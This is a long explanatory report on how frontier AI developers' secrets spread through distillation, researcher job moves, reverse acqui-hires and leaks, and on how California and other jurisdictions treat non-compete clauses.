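# How job moves, leaks and whistleblowing spread AI developers' secrets, and whether secrecy can stop them

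## What an AI developer can keep secret, and how it gets out

A frontier AI developer is a company whose AI models are among the most capable. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, applied the term only to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies train each model by running a program that adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model predicts text well. Further training turns the result into a system that can answer questions, write software or do research. Customers normally pay to send the model requests over the internet and receive answers, while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

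A developer can also hold a model back and use it only inside the company. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for the news site Axios (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates described unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and an argument over whether to keep future ones internal permanently. The public had already seen what one such model could do when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

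Developers' reasons for keeping models internal are partly commercial. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, most of them university researchers or current or former employees of frontier companies, about models good enough to speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected developers to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason for keeping them internal, given in 12 interviews, was that selling the model would help competitors catch up. Ten interviewees mentioned computing power, because chips that are serving customers cannot run experiments. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. Six mentioned the risk that outsiders would copy or misuse the model's abilities.

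Developers also have a financial motive to do the opposite. They depend on investment and revenue, a point that came up in ten interviews. One startup founder put the need at another $20 billion every year, which investors will not supply unless sales grow. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to be interviewed, so the interviews are more useful for identifying motives than for measuring how common each one is.

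Safety is the other reason to withhold a model. Anthropic at first let only a handful of organisations use a Mythos-class model, because it judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later it put a safeguarded version, Fable 5, on general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Withholding may therefore only delay a release, but during the delay the developer can build its next model with a tool that no rival can buy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statements that its staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of its development, and that a preview version made them four times as productive on average. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as upstream of released products,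 because what a company does with its best model today shapes what it can sell later, and when.

### Three kinds of secret

A developer that withholds a model has three things to protect: the fact that the model can do something new, the knowledge of how to build such a model, and the model's weights and code. These get out in different ways, and some are more useful to a rival than others.

A person with no technical training can reveal in one sentence that a model has a certain capability. Readers of Mills's report at rival companies learned that OpenAI and Anthropic had models with rapid gains in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, but learned almost nothing about how to build one. Such news is still useful to competitors, because they learn that a line of work succeeds before spending the money to find out. Charnock and colleagues point to less obvious facts of this kind,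 such as the start of a large training run or a shift of computing power from customers to internal research. They worry that public news of such a shift would push competitors to speed up their own automated research.

Anyone who copies a model's weights and has the hardware can run the model almost at once, and can adapt it without repeating the research behind it. But a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which is too much to memorise or pass on in conversation. A thief has to copy a file, and the developer can keep that file on a limited number of guarded servers.

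An AI developer can also keep secret how it builds its models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, distinguished this knowledge from the weights in *lock down the labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that the theft of an old model's weights would matter little, but that developers were already working out the techniques behind much stronger models and guarding them badly.

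### Algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, gives the fullest account of this know-how. It defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or some similar quality. The definition excludes weights, raw data and computing power. It also excludes what is already public, such as backpropagation (the standard procedure for working out how to adjust the weights), unless a company has packaged it into something of its own.

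They sort insights by the stage of a model's life at which they apply:

- Training insights change what developers train, or how. The best-known example is the transformer, a 2017 design that lets a model weigh every word in a passage against every other at once, and so makes good use of chips that work in parallel.
- Post-training insights improve a model after the expensive first stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer.
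- Inference insights make a finished model cheaper, faster or better in use. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which takes less time than having the large model write every word itself.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list six properties of an insight. Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard the insight is to keep secret, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a rival would want it.

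| Property | The question | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much is there to convey? | One person can memorise a few lines of pseudocode, but not a training system of tens of thousands of lines |
| Access | How many staff need it for their work? | Every engineer or contractor who works with it is another possible way out |
| Medium | Where does it reside: in code, documents, slides, someone's head? | The answer decides whether a thief needs a network intrusion or a conversation |
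| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from the product? | A subtle training trick may leave no trace, while any user can notice that a model reasons in steps before it answers |
| Transferability | Does it work in other models, on other chips, for other tasks? | A widely usable technique is a better target than a niche one |
| Shelf life | How long until it is obsolete, or until someone else finds it? | The advantage may last weeks or years |

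It would be convenient for developers if the most valuable insights were also the bulkiest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 20 experts in May 2025, saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. The transformer is their example of a great advance that could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Its central operation, attention, takes one line of mathematics:

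$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables of numbers that the model computes from the text. Multiplying $Q$ by $K$ scores how relevant each word is to each other word. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a row in $K$, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax function turns them into shares that add up to one. The model then mixes the contents of $V$ in those shares. Google published this design, but an engineer in the field could have taken it away on a napkin. The RAND catalogue also includes an even shorter idea, adding "let's think step by step" to a request, which changes how some models approach a problem.

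Many insights are large, and nobody could memorize a complete training system. But an insight usually exists in several forms. A training recipe may be in the code, in an internal document and in the heads of the people who devised it, so restricting access to the code doesn't stop those people from describing the recipe to others. The main practical difference from weights is that a company can forbid staff to keep weights on their laptops, but people who use a technique every day have to know it.

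A rival still needs chips, data and capable engineers to turn an insight into a working model. A rival that has them may gain more from an insight than from a stolen model, because it can apply the insight to every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rival that had obtained the core of that method before its inventors published it would have had no new model to run, but could have improved every model it later built.

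### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Some know-how, called tacit knowledge, is harder to pass on than a formula. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on how organisations share knowledge, takes up that remark and gives workplace examples: the reasons behind a design decision, the memory of past failures, and unwritten rules of thumb. In an AI company, tacit knowledge would include a feel for which experiments deserve expensive computing time, or for the early signs that a training run is going wrong.

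The boundary with algorithmic insights is blurry. A researcher who knows that a promising method fails may never have written that down, but can tell a rival in one sentence and save them months of work. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sorted their experts' comments, they included both the idea that an insight can be passed on in a 30-minute call and the importance of knowing what does not work.

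Skill and judgment spread more slowly. *Hivemind* attributes much of the failure to share this tacit knowledge to people being busy and not knowing which colleague would benefit. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) treats it as something people learn by working beside someone more experienced, so the expert's time limits how fast it spreads. Written instructions usually depend on tacit knowledge too, because someone has to interpret them and adapt them to the case at hand. A leaked document may therefore be much less useful to a rival than the person who wrote it. An employee who resigns can take a good part of a company's tacit knowledge with them, much more than an eavesdropper would get.

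### What a released product gives away

Once a model is on sale, a rival can learn from it without knowing anyone at the company. The simplest method is to observe its behavior. Its benchmark scores, answers and response times all give hints about its design, and anyone who tries it can see its new abilities.

Distillation lets an engineer copy part of a model's capability without seeing its weights or knowing how the developer produced them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes it as prompting a target model for outputs and training a second model on them (CNAS, 2026). In the simplest version, the engineer sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains the weaker model to answer the same way. If the stronger model shows its reasoning, the engineer can train on that too.

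The US and China quarrelled over distillation in September 2026. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since late 2024. The agencies said the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used resellers that hide their customers' identities. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, including by American companies, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The agencies also call distillation legitimate and useful in general, but they object to the scale, evasion and broken terms of use. Reuters' *China Taps US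 AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that the practice is not illegal.

It is harder to settle how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The agencies call it the core of the six companies' strategy. Helen Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, had told a Senate committee in April that several other factors were at least as important, including real innovation by Chinese engineers. She also listed insiders and network intrusions as ways American secrets could get out. The token count shows that the copying was large, but not how much it contributed to the resulting models, so Toner's reading seems safer.

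Distillation requires querying the model being copied, so withholding a model guards against it. The models that the agencies list as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's targets were all either sold as a service or published by their developers. (The agencies date some of DeepSeek's copying from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to before either model went on sale, which appears to be a dating error.) AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* concludes that a foreign state that waits for public releases will stay months behind, and would need access to the internal models to catch up.

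Withholding a model does not fully protect its secrets. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected developers to keep their largest models to themselves and sell cheaper models distilled from them. A rival could then distil the cheaper models and recover some of the original's ability. A developer that announces a famous proof also reveals that its model can produce one.

### The people who know

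If there is no product to study, a rival can break in, make the discovery independently, or learn from someone who already knows. Break-ins are the obvious danger for weights, but people are the greater danger for insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogued 44 ways of taking insights, six of which had no counterpart in RAND's earlier study of weights, mainly because people can communicate an insight but not a weight file. The six include learning from former employees, drawing staff out in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts, who were judging what is feasible rather than counting incidents, rated the risk from former employees as real even when the attacker is very weak, roughly one person with a few days and $1,000.

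People carry secrets out in three main ways. An employee may take a job with a rival. Someone may leak information, on purpose or by accident, by disclosing it without permission to rivals, the press or the public. Or an insider may blow the whistle by reporting danger or wrongdoing to someone who can act on it. A whistleblower can often make the case by revealing that a dangerous capability exists, without explaining how to build it, while a senior researcher who changes employer may bring methods and judgment developed over years.

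Researchers in three of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues doubted that developers could preserve an advantage by keeping models internal, citing staff who change jobs, espionage and parallel discovery. Whether they are right depends mostly on how fast secrets get out, since a developer loses little if a secret gets out after it has moved on to newer work. Do job moves, leaks and whistleblowing reduce the advantage of a withheld model fast enough to matter, and could a company or a government stop them?

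## What researchers carry when they change employer

An AI researcher who leaves for a rival is not allowed to take the old employer's code, documents or trade secrets, but can take general skill and experience, including tacit knowledge of how to train frontier models and which approaches tend to fail. They also cannot unlearn that a method works once they have seen it. General experience is hard to separate from trade secrets in this field, because a researcher's most useful experience may come from a confidential experiment run last month.

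In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee knows more than half of what the company's chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't. Compartmentalization, which limits each person to the information their work needs, keeps the rest from the employee. Buck and Anders estimate that what an insider learns is worth about 2.5 months of foresight, but they are unsure of the number and were asking what would help a safety researcher rather than a competitor.

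They also doubt that AI companies have many important technical secrets, since models with published weights are not far behind. But they give two examples of secrets that someone could have explained at a new job in a few sentences. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to balance a model's size against the amount of text it trains on. OpenAI was also secretive at first about using reinforcement learning to train models that reason in steps.

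The new employer then has to do most of the work. Suppose a recruit remembers that a certain way of preparing data worked much better than expected. They have to persuade their new colleagues to spend computing time on it. The team has to repeat some of the experiments, because the remembered settings may not suit its own models, data and chips. Then engineers have to build the method into their training code. The recruit mainly saves the team the search for the method, including the attempts that would have failed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company without the chips or engineers to build a whole frontier model might still use the insight to close one gap.

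### Evidence from job records

Learning by hiring is economists' term for a company gaining know-how from its recruits' experience. Two recent studies examined this among AI workers, using employment records from the data company Revelio Labs.

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, asked whether companies become more productive when they hire from employers with many AI staff. They searched 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI terms and found about 1.2 million AI workers. For each of 3,502 listed US companies, they then calculated a score for the places it had hired from:

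$$\text{AI pool}=\sum_i p_i\times\frac{\text{AI workers}_i}{\text{all workers}_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the company's AI recruits who came from employer $i$. A company that recruits mostly from AI-heavy employers gets a high score. Wang and colleagues tested whether such companies sold more than their own materials, capital and workforce would predict.

Companies with higher scores sold slightly more from the same inputs. The estimated effect was around 0.5%. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means a company with twice the score would sell roughly a third of a percent more. Earlier studies of ordinary IT staff had found effects of 2% to 3%, but IT staff are about 2% of the workforce and AI workers only about 0.2%. Adjusting for this difference, Wang and colleagues put the AI effect at two to three times the IT effect.

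Good companies may be better at recruiting from good places, which would produce the same pattern without any learning. To reduce this problem, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly US states enforce non-compete clauses, which bar people from joining a rival for a time. These rules affect whom a company can hire but shouldn't otherwise affect its sales. This analysis found an effect in the same direction.

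The benefit seemed to come only from hiring from firms that had flat hierarchies or often ran quick product experiments. Wang and colleagues think such firms produce generalists, who have worked on more parts of a project and so have more to pass on. This would be important for AI developers if true, but I would not rely on the measure of flatness used.

They divided a firm's headcount by its number of management levels, counting no more than 12. A corporation with 60,000 employees and 12 levels scores 5,000, while a startup with 50 employees and five levels scores 10. The result may therefore mean only that firms benefit from hiring from large employers.

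*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used about 535 million employment records to map job moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia for each year from 2010 to 2022. The 10% of companies that hired the most AI workers received 55.8% of moves by AI workers in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. For other workers, the share stayed near 83%, so AI hiring was approaching the concentration of other hiring.

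To find the companies at the centre of these flows, Li and colleagues used PageRank, a formula first devised for ranking web pages:

$$PR_i=\frac{1-\alpha}{N}+\alpha\sum_j PR_j\,\frac{w_{ji}}{s_j}$$

$N$ is the number of companies, $w_{ji}$ is the number of AI workers who moved from company $j$ to company $i$, $s_j$ is the number who left $j$ for any company on the map, and $\alpha$ is set to 0.85. A company scores highly if it attracts a large share of the people leaving other high-scoring companies.

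Li and colleagues defined the core as the top tenth by this score. In the United States, 72.6% of the AI core stayed in it from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% for non-AI work. Each year, 3.6% of those outside the AI core entered it, compared with 1.1% for non-AI work. A small group of companies was hiring a growing share of AI workers, but the companies in that group kept changing.

A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's (logged) centrality score went with a 2.3% higher enterprise value (roughly the market's price for the whole business) the following year, after allowing for workforce size, assets and cash. Companies that jumped up the ranking were later worth about 10% more than similar companies that hadn't, although the effect on earnings was less clear. Recruits may have brought valuable knowledge, but Li and colleagues accept that good prospects could have attracted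 both recruits and investors.

Neither study measures whether secrets moved. The records contain job titles and dates, which don't show what a recruit told new colleagues, or whether any productivity gain came from a confidential method or from ordinary competence. The records also represent frontier AI developers poorly. Li and colleagues included only listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, and their data end in 2022, before most of the recent competition for staff.

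### Who is moving between frontier developers

More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire published retention rates that, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023.

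| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | not reported |

The retention rates imply that Anthropic lost about 11% of these recruits a year and OpenAI about 18%. SignalFire (2026) puts yearly attrition among engineers at large technology companies at around 9%, but gives no new rates for individual AI developers. The arrivals ratio is harder to interpret because it depends heavily on growth. A company that doubles in size every year will have many arrivals per departure even if its people leave readily.

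Many of those who leave go straight to a competitor. Nolan reports that of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. According to SignalFire's 2025 data, as reported by Fortune (2025), engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse.

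Zeki also found that 19.2% of DeepMind's leavers specialised in language and multimodal models, compared with 15.6% of its joiners, and called this a net loss. But if DeepMind hires about two people for every one who leaves, more of these specialists are still joining than leaving. It may be losing experience, though. Thirteen of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have left. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for that work, joined Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed.

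Noam Shazeer has moved between AI companies three times. He co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper at Google, then left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Google paid about $2.7 billion to bring him back and made him a co-leader of its Gemini models, according to *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 钛媒体. Less than two years later he left for OpenAI.

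Other senior researchers have left to start their own companies. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. The founders bring decades of experience, but they still need outside computing power. Google will supply it and take a stake in the company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

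Money explains some of these moves. Wang and colleagues cite reports that Meta offered leading researchers between $200 million and $500 million in 2025. According to OODA Loop, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers because he thought doing so would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* lists other motives, including access to computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue a preferred approach. Some researchers also expect AI to take over more of their work and want to sell their expertise while employers still pay a premium for it.

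### What Meta got for its money

Meta's recruitment drive is the closest thing to a test of how far a rich company can catch up by hiring. Meta already had chips, data and engineers, and it recruited from several leading developers at once. Its new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said the team had spent nine months rebuilding its AI systems from scratch, including the model architecture, training procedure and data selection.

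The result was respectable but did not put Meta in the lead. *Life After Llama* reported that Muse Spark came first in some tests on health and on combining text with images, but fell short in coding and in agentic work, where a model carries out long tasks by itself. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, thought Meta had arguably lost ground to its competitors, and described the frontier as a race between OpenAI and Anthropic. Meanwhile, several of Meta's prized recruits had left, some for OpenAI.

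Nobody knows what Meta would have built without these people, so the case doesn't show how much they contributed. But it suggests that even a very well-resourced company needs most of a year to turn a group of expert recruits into a model. A recruit who joins a team with a working training system could be useful much sooner, especially if they bring one compact idea. Someone else's knowledge can be hard to use even with access to it. In SemiAnalysis's view, for example, Microsoft failed to make effective use of its access to OpenAI's intellectual property.

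### Hiring the whole team

One person rarely knows a whole training pipeline, but a team might. In a deal often called a reverse acqui-hire, a large company hires a startup's leaders and many of its staff and pays to license its technology, while the startup remains legally independent.

Microsoft made such a deal with the AI developer Inflection in March 2024. It hired the founders and 70 employees, and paid $620 million for a licence to Inflection's models and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to the American Action Forum, a US think tank. Three months later Amazon hired the founders of Adept and about two-thirds of its staff. In July 2025 Google licensed the technology of Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, and hired its two co-founders and part of its research team, as the US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal described in a letter to the competition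 authorities. That December the chipmaker Nvidia made a $20 billion deal of the same kind with the chip startup Groq.

These deals remove two of the obstacles a lone recruit faces. The buyer hires people who already work together, so it gets more of their shared tacit knowledge. It also pays for a licence, so the recruits can openly use the licensed technology in their new jobs. Even so, SemiAnalysis judged that Google was still far from having a compelling agentic coding product after the Windsurf deal.

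These deals usually move knowledge to companies that are already large. Shannon argues that such deals let dominant firms neutralise emerging competitors while avoiding a merger review (*Reverse Acqui-Hires and the Quiet Consolidation of Big Tech*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, said in January 2026 that it was starting to examine them. Regulators had not undone any by then, according to *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (The Star, 2026).

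### Whether mobility spreads an advantage or concentrates it

Job moves can increase a leader's advantage. Every departure takes some knowledge elsewhere, but if the best people keep moving to the leader, it learns more from its rivals than they learn from it. Anthropic, with 22 arrivals per departure, looks like an example. Startups founded by people who left the leaders may also not last as independent competitors. Four co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, left within about a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves its successors.

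When a researcher leaves, the company can replace their skill by hiring someone equally good, but hiring can't make an insight secret again, because the researcher still knows it. One departure may be enough to pass on a compact idea. A rival would need several people to rebuild a large training system, but senior researchers often leave in groups.

Hiring can therefore make the leading companies stronger as a group while reducing the differences between them. Most of the DeepMind leavers whom Zeki tracked went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which have the chips to use the leavers' knowledge. Smaller companies lose people to the same few employers and have less to offer recruits. The core that Li and colleagues identified changed membership, which suggests that outsiders can still join it, at least in the wider AI economy before 2023.

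A developer that responds by becoming more secretive may lose more people. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers, to stop competitors from benefiting. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's hiring position worsened at about the same time, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the lab less attractive to people who want to publish. Current and former staff also blamed rivals' pay offers, low morale and the prospect of valuable shares at OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear how much the publication rules contributed.

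## Why California employers cannot forbid a move to a rival

An employer that wants to keep a researcher's knowledge from a rival can usually put a non-compete clause in the employment contract. If the researcher then joins a competitor, the employer can ask a judge to stop them from working there. Such a clause has no legal force in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have their headquarters. The current *Business and Professions Code section 16600*, reproduced by Public.Law, voids any contract to the extent that it restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. A researcher can therefore leave one California developer and immediately start at another, whatever they signed, provided they don't take or use trade secrets.

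### How California got the rule

California adopted the rule long before it had a technology industry. *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (Gilson, 1999) traces it to David Dudley Field, a New York lawyer who campaigned to replace judge-made law with written codes. Field finished a civil code for New York in 1865, but the state never enacted it. California needed a code more, because its courts were working with a confusing mixture of Spanish, Mexican and English law. It adopted Field's code in 1872, including the clause on restraint of trade, without giving a reason for wanting that clause.

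Field may not have been thinking about employees. He complained that courts had become dangerously willing to allow contracts in restraint of trade, but the two cases he cited were about sales, one of a share in a Hudson River steamboat and the other of a law practice. Courts in Massachusetts and New York kept enforcing non-competes whose length and scope they thought reasonable, much as English courts did.

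The exceptions also date from Field's code. Someone who sells a business may promise the buyer not to open a competing one nearby, and partners who split up may make a similar promise to each other. California later extended the exceptions to members of limited liability companies. A startup founder who sells all their shares to a larger developer can therefore agree not to compete with it, but an engineer who owns no part of the startup cannot, as Vaquill's *California Non-Compete Section 16600 in 2026* (2026) points out. In a reverse acqui-hire, where the startup stays independent, even the founders may fall outside the exception unless they give up their shares.

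California judges have applied the rule strictly. In 1965 and 1972 they struck down plans that took away former employees' pension or profit-sharing benefits if they went to work for a competitor. The courts treated this financial penalty as a restraint on competing, even though the employers hadn't forbidden it.

By the 2000s, employers were trying narrower clauses. Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in Los Angeles, had agreed not to serve clients he had worked for there for 18 months after leaving. The agreement also restricted him from soliciting the office's other clients and its staff. When Andersen collapsed in 2002, the bank HSBC offered him a job if he first gave up all claims against Andersen. He refused, lost both his job and the offer, and sued. The trial court upheld the agreement because he could still practise as an accountant. Federal judges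 had accepted narrow restraints on similar grounds, and many employers had added them to their contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Supreme Court Affirms Ban on Noncompetition and Nonsolicitation Agreements* (2008).

The Supreme Court of California's *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008) ended that practice. The court held that a non-compete is void unless it fits one of the statutory exceptions, however little it restrains the employee. It left open whether an employer may use a non-compete to protect trade secrets. Some earlier judges had suggested that an employer might, but Gilson found no case in which a California court had enforced a non-compete for that reason.

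### The 2024 amendments and contracts signed elsewhere

California employers kept using non-competes they could not enforce. An employee who doesn't know the law may still turn down a job offer because of one. The state legislature responded with two laws that took effect in January 2024. *California Doubles Down on its Noncompete Prohibition* (Devitt, Costello and O'Donnell, 2024) explains these laws for employers.

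The first, AB 1076, wrote the Edwards decision into section 16600, so that non-competes are void "no matter how narrowly tailored". It also made it unlawful to include one in an employment contract. Employers had until 14 February 2024 to notify current staff, and anyone who had worked for them since the start of 2022, in writing that any such clause was void. Those that failed to do so risked a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The amended section also covers contracts to which the restrained person is not a party, so two AI developers that agreed not to hire each other's researchers would probably break it.

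The second law, SB 699, added a section on contracts signed outside California. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, a non-compete that is void in California is unenforceable wherever and whenever it was signed, and an employer must not try to enforce it even if the employee worked in another state. Employees can sue for damages and recover their legal fees if they win, but an employer that wins cannot recover its fees.

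It is unclear how far California can impose this on other states. Fisher Phillips' *One Year of California's New Non-Compete Law* (2025) describes several competing readings. The new section may protect anyone who comes to live or work in California, whatever they signed before. It may stop California companies from using non-competes with their staff in other states. A few litigants have argued that any employee in the country can use it, even if neither the employee nor the employer has a connection to California. No California appellate court had settled the matter by January 2025. An employer could also argue that the law burdens commerce between states in a way the US Constitution forbids.

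Early federal decisions went mostly against employees. A California court refused to free a Nevada resident from his contract with a Maryland company because the employee was not a Californian. In another case, a Tennessee resident had a California employer, but the judge sent his case back to Tennessee. The closest parallel to an AI researcher's move is the case of Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the Massachusetts betting company DraftKings who moved to California to work for a competitor. A federal appeals court upheld an order that enforced his non-compete under Massachusetts law, and did not accept that California had a materially greater interest in the dispute than Massachusetts.

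The same appeals court had decided a similar case in the early 1990s. Gilson recounts how a manager at Ferrofluidics, a New England maker of seals for chip-making equipment, moved to California to start a competing business, partly because lawyers had told him that the state did not generally recognise non-competes. Each side hurried to file in its preferred court. The New Hampshire court, where the employer had filed, ruled first and enforced his non-compete for three years.

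Researchers who already work in California are safer. Another state law, section 925 of the Labor Code, limits an employer's power to make California staff fight such disputes outside the state. But Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) notes an exception for employees whose own lawyer helped negotiate the contract. That exception might matter more for AI researchers than for most people, since anyone negotiating a pay package worth tens of millions of dollars probably has a lawyer.

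### The rules in other places

In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule that would have banned almost all new non-competes nationwide from September of that year and cancelled most existing ones, except those of senior executives. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside before it took effect, ruling that the commission had exceeded its powers and acted arbitrarily. According to the FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026), the commissioners voted 3–1 in September 2025 to drop their appeals, and the rule was removed from federal regulations on 12 February 2026. The commission still brings non-compete cases against individual employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons 2024 Non-Compete Rule, Signals Priority in Non-Compete Enforcement Actions*.

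That leaves non-competes to the states, which are moving in different directions. Washington, where Microsoft and Amazon are based, has passed a law banning them from mid-2027. Florida passed a law in 2025 that lets employers hold well-paid staff to a non-compete, or to a paid notice period, for up to four years.

The most important exception for frontier AI is Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. English courts enforce non-competes they consider reasonable. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that the company has used such clauses to keep staff, especially those working on its Gemini models, from joining OpenAI or Microsoft for months after they resign. Some senior researchers reportedly face a year of garden leave, during which the company pays them but bars them from starting a new job. Google defended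 its practice as standard.

Garden leave makes a researcher's knowledge older by the time a rival can use it, and makes the researcher harder to hire. According to Business Today's *Amid AI race, Google paying DeepMind staff to do nothing* (2025), six months is the common restriction, and one former employee asked who would want to sign someone who could not start for a year, which is "forever in AI". The employer pays a senior salary for no work, so it has a reason to reserve the longest periods for the people who know most.

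California's 2024 law seems to cover a DeepMind researcher who leaves London for San Francisco. But courts elsewhere do not have to follow it, and a researcher with a home or family in Britain could not easily ignore an English court order.

### Do these rules spread knowledge?

Researchers have studied California's rule for decades because it might help explain Silicon Valley's success. In the 1970s and 1980s, Route 128, a belt of computer companies around Boston, was a serious competitor to the region. Silicon Valley then thrived in one new technology after another, while Route 128 declined along with the minicomputers it specialised in. AnnaLee Saxenian, who wrote the best-known history of the two regions, attributed the difference to culture. In her account, Californian engineers changed jobs often and took what they had learned with them, while engineers in Massachusetts tended to stay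 with one employer.

Gilson argued that the law had shaped the culture. California, unlike Massachusetts, didn't enforce non-competes, so Californian employers that tried to keep their engineers failed and eventually accepted turnover. He thought turnover was especially important for tacit knowledge, which spreads best when the people who have it change jobs.

He also explained why companies would not choose free movement on their own. In symbols that Gilson does not use, let $b$ be what a company gains from the know-how its recruits bring, and $c$ what it loses when its own staff leave. Its net gain then depends on what it and its rivals do:

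| | Rivals let staff leave | Rivals restrict staff |
|---|---|---|
| Company lets staff leave | $b-c$ | $-c$ |
| Company restricts staff | $b$ | $0$ |

If $b$ is larger than $c$, every company does better when all of them let people leave than when none do. But each company can avoid losing $c$ by restricting its own staff, whatever its rivals decide, so they all restrict and gain nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. California's law prevents this outcome by taking away the option to restrict.

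The argument is plausible, but comparing two regions can't establish it. Silicon Valley and Route 128 differed in many other ways, and one of them was bound to do better even if the law made no difference. Gilson himself warned other regions not to expect the same success from copying the law.

In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer used monthly survey data on college-educated men and found more job changes in Silicon Valley's computer industry than in computer clusters outside California. Computer workers elsewhere in California changed jobs about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which suggests that state law plays some part. A man in California's computer industry was 56% more likely to change jobs in a given month than the average Californian, according to the Cato Institute's *Should Noncompetes Be Enforced*.

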